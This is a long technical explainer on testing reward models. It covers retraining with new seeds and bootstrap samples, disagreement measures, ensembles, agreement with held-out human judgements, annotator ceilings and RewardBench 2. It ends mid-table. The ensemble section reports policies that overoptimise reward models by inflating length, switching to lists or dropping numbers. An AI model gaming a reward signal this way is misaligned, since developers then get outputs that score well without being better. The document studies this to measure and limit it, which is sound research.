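Retraining a reward model with a new random seed, or on preferences from other annotators, would change some of its scores. Tests on a single trained model can't measure how much, so a tester retrains the model several times, changing one thing at a time, and scores the same responses with every version.

### Resampling prompts and annotators

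Collecting new preference data for each retraining would be expensive, so developers can use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that simulates new data by resampling existing data.

1. From a dataset with $N$ prompts, draw $N$ prompts at random with replacement, and keep every preference pair that belongs to each one. Some prompts appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all.
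2. Train a reward model on this sample with the original settings.
3. Repeat both steps, for instance ten times.
4. Score one fixed set of responses with all the models. These should preferably come from the policy that the developer intends to train.

Resampling individual pairs instead of prompts would make the reward model look more stable than it is. When an InstructGPT annotator ranked nine responses to a prompt, the ranking produced 36 pairs. A sample of pairs is almost certain to include some of those 36, so nearly every retrained model would learn from the same ranking. If the tester resamples prompts, more than a third of the models would be trained without it.

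A tester can also resample the data by annotator, keeping or dropping all of each person's labels together. This shows whether the scores depend on the tastes of a few people. With only five or ten annotators, though, the estimate will be imprecise.

Another option is to train two reward models on separate parts of the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Anthropic did this in its early work on RLHF, using one model to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both models' scores improved, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues add that this comparison may understate the problem, because both reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data.

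### Four measures of disagreement

The most basic measure is the variance of a score difference across the retrained models $r_1,\dots,r_M$:

$$\mathrm{Var}_m\big[r_m(x,y_1)-r_m(x,y_2)\big]$$

The variance of a single score would be misleading, because it includes the arbitrary constant $C(x)$ that each model adds to a prompt's scores.

The stability of a ranking depends on the mean score difference as well as the variance. If the score differences are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, a retrained model reverses the average ranking with probability $\Phi(-\mu/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 0.06% for a pair with a mean difference of 5 and a variance of 2.37, but 37% for a pair with a mean difference of 0.1 and a variance of only 0.09.

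The flip rate measures these reversals. Here it means the share of preference pairs that two retrained models rank differently, averaged over all combinations of two models. If eight of ten models prefer response A and two prefer response B, 16 of the 45 combinations disagree, so the flip rate for that preference pair is about 36%.

When each prompt has several responses, a tester can calculate the Spearman rank correlation between two models' rankings of them. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

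For best-of-n sampling, the most relevant measure is how often two models pick the same response. Models that pick at random agree with probability $1/n$. Low agreement may do little harm if the top responses are about equally good, so a tester should also score each model's pick with the other models and see how far it falls below their own picks.

### What each kind of retraining isolates

| What changes | What the disagreement reflects | What it can't reveal |
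|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Starting weights of the new layer, order of the training examples | Errors due to the preference data or the base model |
| Sample of prompts or annotators | The limited amount of preference data | Biases that run through the whole dataset |
| Pretraining seed | Chance differences in what the base model learned | Biases of the pretraining text and the architecture |
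| Base model | Architecture, size, pretraining text and earlier fine-tuning | Biases in the preference data |

Training on a new sample also changes the order of the examples, so a tester can't hold the effect of the seed completely fixed. It is simpler to train one group of models with a new sample and a new seed each time, and a second group on the same data with only the seed changed. Suppose the variance of a score difference is 0.5 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. If the two effects add up, data sampling accounts for the remaining variance of about 0.3.

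Resampling can't reveal a bias that is present throughout the dataset. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs, it will win about 60% in every bootstrap sample, and every retrained model can learn the same preference for length.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly the same accuracy

In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of seeds on reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and checking whether a summary is faithful to its source.

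Accuracy on held-out data hardly varied. The standard deviation across the 25 models was below one percentage point in eight of the nine combinations of task and size, and 1.2 points in the ninth. Yet the models often chose different responses in best-of-16 sampling, as the table shows for the two tasks with preference data.

| Task and model size | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Same best-of-16 pick, same pretraining seed | Same best-of-16 pick, different pretraining seeds |
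|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time in every row. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often, so a test that changes only the fine-tuning seed understates how much the scores depend on chance. With the same pretraining seed, larger models agreed less often than smaller ones. With different pretraining seeds, agreement rose slightly with size on helpfulness but not on summaries. These models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not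 apply to recent ones, but the experiment shows that reward models with similar accuracy can often select different responses.

The disagreement also meant that models overrated the summaries they picked. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its own picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those picks at 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds scored them at 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a model from a different pretraining run scored the picks. The true exaggeration may be larger, because all the models had learned from the same preferences.

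Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to write summaries, sampled five summaries per prompt at regular intervals, and calculated the rank correlation between the reward models' scores. The correlation fell as training went on, most of all with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds. A tester who measures stability only on the starting policy's responses will therefore overestimate it.

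### Ten sets of scores from one network

Disagreement also varies between subjects. The evidence comes from ten reward models in two papers by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). Both papers report the same base model, set of about 50,000 preference pairs, training times and number of trained weights, so they describe one experiment and count as one piece of evidence.

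The table shows the average variance across the ten models, on a scale where scores run from 1 to 20.

| RewardBench category | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning, most of the variation in the models' raw scores came from an offset that applied equally to both responses. If the models' errors on the two responses had been independent and equally large, the variance of the score difference would have been about 9.4 instead of 0.09. On chat, much more of the disagreement was about the size of the gap between the two responses' scores.

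Banerjee and colleagues describe the models as independently trained, but the ten share almost everything. The team trained one reward model on Gemma 2B for an epoch and then froze its internal layers. They added nine new output layers beside the original one and trained all ten on the same data for another half epoch. The models therefore differ only in how they convert the same hidden vector $h$ into a score. With $w_m$ for the weights of output layer $m$, the variance of a score difference is

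$$(h_1-h_2)^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w_m)\,(h_1-h_2)$$

This variance shrinks with the square of the distance between the two hidden vectors. The low variance for reasoning may therefore mean only that the two responses have similar hidden vectors, as a correct program and a copy with one bug might. The average score difference could then be tiny too, and the rankings could still flip often. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that relative preferences are much more consistent on reasoning, but they would need flip rates to show it.

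Some of the disagreement may also come from incomplete training. With the low learning rate and 2,060 training steps, the optimiser could move each weight in the new layers by only about 0.01. Common software starts the weights in a layer of this width at random values of about that size or larger, so the trained layers may still have depended heavily on their starting values. The experiment shows that different output layers can disagree, but full retraining could produce more or less disagreement.

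### How the choice of comparisons affects the scores

A seed test also shows how large a difference between two training methods has to be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured how much their results varied by chance and treated a difference as significant only if it reached 2 percentage points on RewardBench 2, or 0.8 points on benchmarks of the language models they fine-tuned.

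One study compared ten preference datasets that used the same prompts but paired different responses, with language models in place of human annotators. Training the same base model on each dataset raised its RewardBench 2 score by between 10.0 and 33.9 points. The gap between the smallest and largest gains was about twelve times the threshold for chance. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Pairing the responses that a judge rated highest and lowest gave a gain of 31.8 points, while a cheaper method that predicted which responses would be far apart gave 31.2.

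With one of the datasets, Melikidze and colleagues tested whether disagreement is a good guide to which pairs need labels. They used an ensemble of small networks on a shared base to estimate the uncertainty of each comparison, and labelled the most uncertain pair for each prompt. This gave a gain of 29.7 points, compared with 27.8 for random pairs. The 1.9-point difference falls just short of their threshold, so labelling the most uncertain pairs may be hardly better than labelling at random, at least with this kind of ensemble.

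*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why the structure of preference data matters. It represents the data as a network of responses. Some links are comparisons by annotators, and others join responses whose rewards the base model already relates, for example because they have similar meanings. To estimate how much better one response is than another, the reward model has to combine the evidence along the paths between them. The theory measures uncertainty by the variance of this estimate.

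A simplified case with independent, normally distributed errors shows the idea. Suppose that each comparison estimates a score difference with a variance of 1. If annotators compared A with B and B with C, the estimated difference between A and C is the sum of two estimates and has a variance of 2. If they also compared A with C directly, the best combination of the two estimates has a variance of

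$$\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{1}\right)^{-1}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The extra comparison cuts the variance to a third, so a reward model should be most stable for responses connected by many short paths of comparisons.

Qiu and colleagues use the theory to compare two ways of producing responses. Normally a language model writes each response separately. In their alternative, the responses to a prompt share opening passages and then branch like a tree, and annotators compare complete responses from the same tree. Qiu and colleagues prove that this can reduce uncertainty by a factor of up to the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ for a dataset of size $n$. This expression grows slowly, from 3.6 at 1,000 to 5.3 at a million, and the actual factor also depends on an unknown constant. On three language tasks, the method won 65% of comparisons with the baselines on average.

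That win rate supports the method but doesn't measure uncertainty. The theory also assumes that a trained reward model combines the available evidence about as well as possible. A more direct test would bootstrap both kinds of dataset, retrain on each resample, and compare the variance of the score differences.

Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the uncertainty about every score difference shrinks to zero as the data grow, the reward model's score differences approach those of an idealised human reward function. Their proof assumes that annotators' judgements equal that function plus random noise. If annotators consistently overrate long answers, more data will still reduce the uncertainty, but the scores will converge to values that overrate long answers too.

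### The same preferences on different base models

In Qiu's theory, the base model supplies some of the links, so two base models could generalise differently from the same comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found such a difference. They began with ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and scored one-word answers to 54 prompts about the best or worst thing in the world. The answers came from a list that psychologists use to identify two kinds of value:

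- agency, or the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"
- communion, or relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship"

For the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and ranked communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

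Public reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference pairs and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training, narrowed during the first third, and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it.

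The same amount of data didn't close the gap for a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B. Its reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and still differed from both of the others after training on more than 100,000 pairs. On the 77,000-pair dataset, its preference for communion seemed to grow during training. Developers therefore can't assume that 100,000 pairs is enough for every base model. Two public reward models by another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strongly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

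The base models showed the same split before any reward training. When asked for the greatest thing ever, Llama models gave relatively more probability to "Freedom" and Gemma models to "Love". This held in all 21 comparisons between instruction-tuned models from the two families, with model sizes ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds in their retraining experiments, so they can't compare the gap with ordinary variation between seeds. However, the gap has the same direction across two datasets and ten public models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiments also trained small adapters instead of all the weights, and full training might override more of what the reward model inherits from the base model.

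The gap doesn't show which reward model is wrong. If the preference data rarely compare freedom with love, annotators have left open how to rank them, and the base model determines the ranking. Retraining with new seeds or bootstrap samples wouldn't reveal this, because every retrained model would start from the same base model and rank them in a similar way.

### Errors that retrained models share

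Suppose two reward models are each right on 90% of pairs and agree on 95%. On the 5% where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Since they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 2.5% of pairs. Each is wrong on 10% in total, so both are wrong on 7.5%, which is three quarters of each model's errors.

For any two equally accurate models with accuracy $a$ and agreement $g$, the share of errors they have in common is

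$$1-\frac{1-g}{2(1-a)}$$

The table applies this to models that are 90% accurate.

| Agreement | Both wrong | Share of each model's errors that is shared | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% (independent errors) | 1% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 7.5% | 75% | 7.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

If two models are each wrong on 10% of pairs and agree on 95% of them, their agreement lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 7.9%. Agreement would be strong evidence that they were right if their errors were independent. Adding a third model with the same accuracy and the same rate of agreement with each of the other two would hardly help. A majority vote of the three would be wrong on at least 7.5% of pairs, and on up to 12.5% if their errors overlapped unfavourably.

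Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If annotators mislabelled 5% of the pairs, two perfect models would both appear to be wrong on every mislabelled pair. A developer should therefore have annotators recheck a sample of the pairs that both models got "wrong" before concluding that the models share a fault.

Disagreement is easier to interpret, because two models that rank a pair differently can't both be right. Their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate, which can be measured without labelling the pairs. When Eisenstein and colleagues had two reward models choose between two responses, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed 19% to 22% of the time, so their average error rate on those responses must have been at least about 10%. The true rate could be much higher, since this minimum doesn't count errors that both models made.

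### Why ensembles only partly prevent overoptimisation

An ensemble combines the scores of several retrained models, so that an error by one member has less effect. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five. In best-of-64 sampling of summaries with the 3-billion-parameter models, a single reward model's picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and using different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons. A language model that hadn't seen the preference data also favoured the ensembles over single models.

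More cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or subtracting the standard deviation, gave little or no further benefit. During reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds were the least likely to show overoptimisation, but it still occurred with the smallest reward models.

Some faults appeared in every member, and averaging couldn't remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies' outputs with the preference data.

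- **Helpfulness:** About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data took the form of a list. After training, the share rose to roughly half for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- **Summaries:** Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but training against the ensemble doubled the length of the policy's summaries. The longest passage copied from the source also doubled.
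- **Factual consistency:** Summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them less likely to contain a false statement but also less informative.

In each case, all the ensemble members scored the change as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble is useful for flagging borderline cases similar to its training data, but that its members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy moves far from that data. The variance of their scores may then be low where the errors are largest.

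Variance can still help with errors that the members don't share. Banerjee and colleagues subtract an average from each reward and divide the result by its variance across an ensemble, so uncertain scores have less influence on training. Their ensemble consisted of 20 output layers on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the layers were right on only 58.6% of held-out pairs on average. At the largest distance from the starting policy, the probability that Qwen2.5 7B ended up worse than it started was 64.3% with ordinary PPO and 4.7% with the adjusted reward. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 37.8% and 24.7%. However, they used another reward model as a proxy for true quality, and it came from the same project as the training preferences, so the two may share some errors.

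The number of retrained models matters too. In simulations where Banerjee and colleagues knew the true rewards, ignoring uncertainty led to a worse policy 3.4% of the time. Estimating the variance from five models reduced this to 2.3%, but estimating it from three raised it to 5.2% because the estimates were too noisy. Three retrainings are therefore too few for a developer to identify which individual scores to distrust.

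A more informative ensemble would combine reward models built on different base models and trained on preferences from different annotators, since these are less likely to share faults. Even then, a developer should ask people to judge some of the responses that every member scores highly, because a fault that all the members share won't make their scores disagree.

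## Agreement with held-out human judgements

The direct test of alignment is how often a reward model predicts human judgements it wasn't trained on. Agreement among retrained reward models can't replace this test, because they can share a fault. The test's result depends on which judgements the developer kept out of training, how much people agree with one another, and how many judgements the test contains.

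### What to keep out of training

The simplest hold-out is a random sample of the preference pairs, for example 10%, with the other 90% used for training. Both sets come from the same annotators, the same language models and often the same prompts, so a good score shows only that the reward model did more than memorise its training pairs. Holding out every pair from certain annotators, language models or prompts is more informative.

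To hold out prompts, a developer puts all the pairs for a prompt in either the training set or the test set. Splitting individual pairs at random would put parts of the same annotator's ranking in both. Prompts from a separate test dataset can also end up in the training data, which makes the test too easy. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork's developers removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, leaving about 80,000.

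Holding out annotators tests whether a reward model has learned widely shared preferences or the tastes of the people who labelled its training data. In an early test of this kind, for InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI divided its annotators into five groups, then trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group in turn. The models matched 69.6% of the held-out annotators' preferences, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had trained on. Gehrmann's remark that the InstructGPT paper doesn't evaluate its reward model is therefore slightly too strong.

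OpenAI also hired a separate group of annotators who produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the original annotators did. Both results suggest that the annotators had similar preferences, but they were all contractors from the same suppliers, so neither result shows how well the reward model represents the wider public.

Testing a reward model on held-out annotators requires a dataset that records who gave each label. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, does this for the 227 annotators in its training data, according to *RE-PO* (2025).

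Reward models also have to score responses from language models that didn't contribute to their training data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen models each ranked responses from their own family higher than the other reward models did. The difference was slight but statistically significant, and it appeared regardless of which preference data the reward models were trained on. A test should therefore include responses from several families, including some absent from the training data.

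The last option is to hold out a time period. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract in which a supplier delivers preference data in weekly batches, so a developer can train on the early batches and test on the last one. Accuracy may fall because users now ask for different things, the annotators' instructions have changed, or a newer policy wrote the responses. This split can't separate those causes. Lambert also expects developers to discard more of the early data for poor quality. If the later labels are cleaner, they will be easier to predict, which could hide a real decline.

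### Accuracy, chance agreement and calibration

Pairwise accuracy needs a rule for equal scores. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives them half credit:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[r_i^+>r_i^-]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[r_i^+=r_i^-]\Big)$$

Here $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in pair $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Ties are rare for scalar models but common for judges that rate responses from 1 to 10. With half credit for ties, a judge that gives every response the same rating gets 50%, the same as guessing.

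Chance-corrected agreement measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what guessing would produce. The usual form is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For preference pairs in random order, $p_e$ is 50%, so an accuracy of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one label is very common. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language-model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources. But 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported". If each judge used that label at that rate, chance alone would produce about 75% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.37.

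Kappa doesn't correct for superficial cues such as length, so a tester should also compare the reward model's accuracy with a word counter's.

Calibration concerns the size of score differences. When a calibrated reward model predicts an 80% preference, people prefer that response 80% of the time. To measure it, a tester sorts pairs into bins by the predicted probability of the favoured response and calculates the expected calibration error:

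$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{average prediction}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of pairs in bin $b$. Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% preference in every pair but is right on only 75% of them. Its calibration error is 15 percentage points. A 90% prediction corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 and a 75% prediction to one of 1.1, so halving every score would correct the error without changing any ranking. Accuracy can't reveal such a fault.

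A developer who wants to send doubtful cases to people also needs to know whether the least confident predictions are the ones most likely to be wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a reward model that draws many possible scores for each response from a learned distribution. The more two responses' scores overlap, the less certain the model is about which response is better. On pairs that tested helpfulness, accuracy was 80.8% overall and 88.1% after excluding the least certain 30%, so accuracy on the excluded pairs must have been about 64%. The same procedure raised accuracy by only one point when the model had to choose correct computer programs, so a developer should check how well uncertainty predicts errors on each kind of task.

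### The ceiling set by disagreement among people

No reward model can match every label if annotators disagree. To estimate the highest possible accuracy, suppose that people share an underlying view of which response is better, and that each annotator's label matches it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both labels match the view or both miss it:

$$p=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2p-1}}{2}$$

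If two annotators agree 73% of the time, $q$ is 84%, so a perfect predictor of the underlying view would match single labels only 84% of the time.

A reward model that is right about the underlying view with probability $a$, and whose errors are independent of the annotators', has a measured accuracy of

$$m=aq+(1-a)(1-q)$$

A measured accuracy of 72% then corresponds to about 82% against the underlying view. InstructGPT's figures were similar. Its annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and its reward models matched 72.4% of the labels from annotators in their training set.

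The calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult. If people were instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, two annotators would still agree 73% of the time, but no predictor could match more than 73% of single labels, so a measured accuracy of 72% would be close to the ceiling. With independent labels, 73% agreement is compatible with any ceiling between 73% and 84%. A developer needs several labels per pair to locate the ceiling within that range.

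Real pairs vary in difficulty. Wang, He and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides on 45.6% of MultiPref's pairs when asked for an overall preference, but their judgements of harmlessness were fully consistent for 87.1% of examples. A single ceiling on agreement for all qualities would be too high for some and too low for others.

Collecting more labels per example raises the ceiling on agreement. If each annotator matches the underlying view 84% of the time, the majority of three will match it 93% of the time. Some developers instead drop disputed examples. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Such filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, but accuracy on them will probably overstate how well a reward model handles the full range of cases.

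Annotators may also make the same mistakes. If they all favour confident answers, that shared bias will raise their agreement without making them more accurate, and the formula will count the bias as part of the underlying view.

A person may not have a settled view to predict. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so the 68.0% figure has a margin of error of at least 11 points. If these were two-way choices with independent errors, a perfect predictor of a person's underlying preference would match a single answer 80% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because participants could also answer "about the same".

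*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express stable preferences, some depend on how the question is asked, and others reflect no preference at all. Averaging labels can remove random errors, but the result still doesn't measure a preference if people had none.

Preference strength helps separate clear cases from doubtful ones. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined 7,165 votes from the HelpSteer3 dataset, withholding each vote and comparing it with the other annotators' votes on the same pair. When the other annotators' preferences were stronger, the withheld vote agreed with them more often. The analysis included only pairs on which the others all favoured the same response, so it doesn't cover the most disputed cases. Still, developers who normally discard preference strength could keep it in the test set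 and report accuracy separately for strong and slight preferences.

### Sampling error

A small test can make one reward model look better than another by chance. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $a$ measured on $N$ independent pairs is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

The 95% margin of error is 2.7 percentage points for an accuracy of 75% on 1,000 pairs, and 7.6 points for an accuracy of 40% on 160 items. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

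Pairs that share a prompt or an annotator carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs, so the formula gives too small a margin of error. A tester can get a better estimate by resampling whole prompts or annotators, as in the bootstrap for retraining.

When two reward models are tested on the same items, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Suppose they score 40% and 45% on 160 items. If only the first model is right on 16 items and only the second is right on 24, the margin of error on the difference is 7.7 points. If those counts are 0 and 8, the margin is 3.4 points. The 5-point lead could be due to chance in the first case but probably isn't in the second.

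### The construction of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, which reduces the risk of leakage. In five domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table shows how Malik and colleagues decided which response was correct.

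| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Contains no factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where they agreed |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | A majority vote of model answers, then a manual check of every item |
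| Safety | 450 | Rightly declines all or part of a request | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check of half the items |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The instructions given to the model that wrote each response |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | The researchers |

People individually checked the labels for about 510 items, or 27% of the benchmark. A program determined the labels for another 9%, and the rest depend on language models' judgements or on the instructions used to write the responses. If a reward model makes the same factual error as both factuality judges, the benchmark will count that error as correct.

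Malik and colleagues based the labels in RewardBench 2 on correctness because people's preferences are subjective, so a high score is only indirect evidence of agreement with those preferences. More than half of the items in the factuality domain use errors that a language model was asked to insert, although the team found that reward models had more trouble with errors that arose naturally.

The Ties domain tests whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a reward model has no reason to prefer "red" strongly to "green". The score combines two checks:

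- whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one
- whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones

Suppose three correct answers score 5.0, 4.8 and 4.5, and the best incorrect one scores 2.0. The gap is 2.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the reward model passes both checks. If the correct answers scored 8, 5 and 3, it would pass only the first check.

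The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The table compares three leading models from the time of the benchmark's release with two that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented soon afterwards.

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Factuality | Safety | Mathematics | Ties | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash preview | 77.2 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 90.9 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 86.7 |
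| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 37.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 69.9 | 83.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.2 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 98.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 86.5 | 67.8 | 87.9 | 97.3 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 99.2 |

The first three averages are too close to rank with confidence, because each has a margin of error of about 2 points. Gemini was much better at checking precise instructions, while Claude was better at spotting factual errors. The later Skywork models improved most clearly on precise instructions.

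These are 2025 models, and newer ones may score higher. Scores also depend on the model version and the prompt. *VERA* (2026) lists a published average of 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Malik and colleagues measured 67.7 for a preview version.

*VERA* also shows why the domain scores matter. After training on chatbot preferences and another model's judgements, without a specific safety objective, an 8-billion-parameter judge improved in five of the six domains, but its safety accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4%. A test on held-out pairs from the same training sources could easily have missed that loss.

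### Predicting chatbot users' votes

A reward model can do well on RewardBench 2 and still predict people's choices poorly. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models on prompts from LM Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The first was LM Arena's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on more than five million human preferences. The second was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 78.2 on RewardBench 2.

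| Domain | Pairs | LM Arena's reward model | Public Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The margins of error range from about 4 to 8 points, so the public model's result on coding is barely distinguishable from guessing. Noisy votes can't fully explain this, because the other model predicted many more of the same votes. In RewardBench 2, the task is mostly to pick a correct answer from among wrong ones, whereas a user may have to choose between two correct answers that differ in detail or style.

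LM Arena's model also had an advantage because it had learned from a very large number of human preferences and its developers run the site that supplied the test preferences, although Li and colleagues describe these as held out. Votes from another site, or from annotators with written instructions, would be a stricter test. Li and colleagues also left out ties, so the accuracies cover only cases where the user had a clear preference.

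Li and colleagues then used each reward model to rank 18 language models. For coding, mathematics and other expert knowledge, the rankings from LM Arena's reward model had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the site's public leaderboards. The Skywork model's rankings had correlations of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25. Its correlation was lowest for expert knowledge even though it predicted votes better there than for coding, possibly because random errors cancel out across prompts but errors favouring a particular language model's style don't. With only 18 language models, however, the correlations are imprecise.

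The low calibration errors in the same paper measure how closely *DualEval*'s predictions match preferences derived from reward-model scores. They aren't based on users' votes, so they don't show that either reward model is well calibrated to people.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studies open-ended requests, reward-model scores also had only a modest rank correlation with average human ratings, at 0.33. The figure was 0.31 for language-model judges and 0.36 for scores based only on how predictable the text was to a language model. If the calculation pooled responses to different prompts, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores would have lowered the reward models' correlation.

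### Whose judgement counts

Lambert notes that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. These workers may differ from the models' users in their instructions, expertise and working conditions. Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the responses. That person knows best what they wanted, but may reward a response for agreeing with them.

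The conditions under which people judge can matter as much as who they are. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs, then trained a reward model on each. When the annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had guidance for each example and could use search engines and language models, their labels raised it by 3.2 points. Quick human judgements may therefore be a poor standard for questions that require checking facts or running code.

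There may be no single correct label on matters of taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those wishes and another designed to avoid them. The reward model normally gets no information about the user, whereas RMGAP puts the difference between users into the prompt.

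| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
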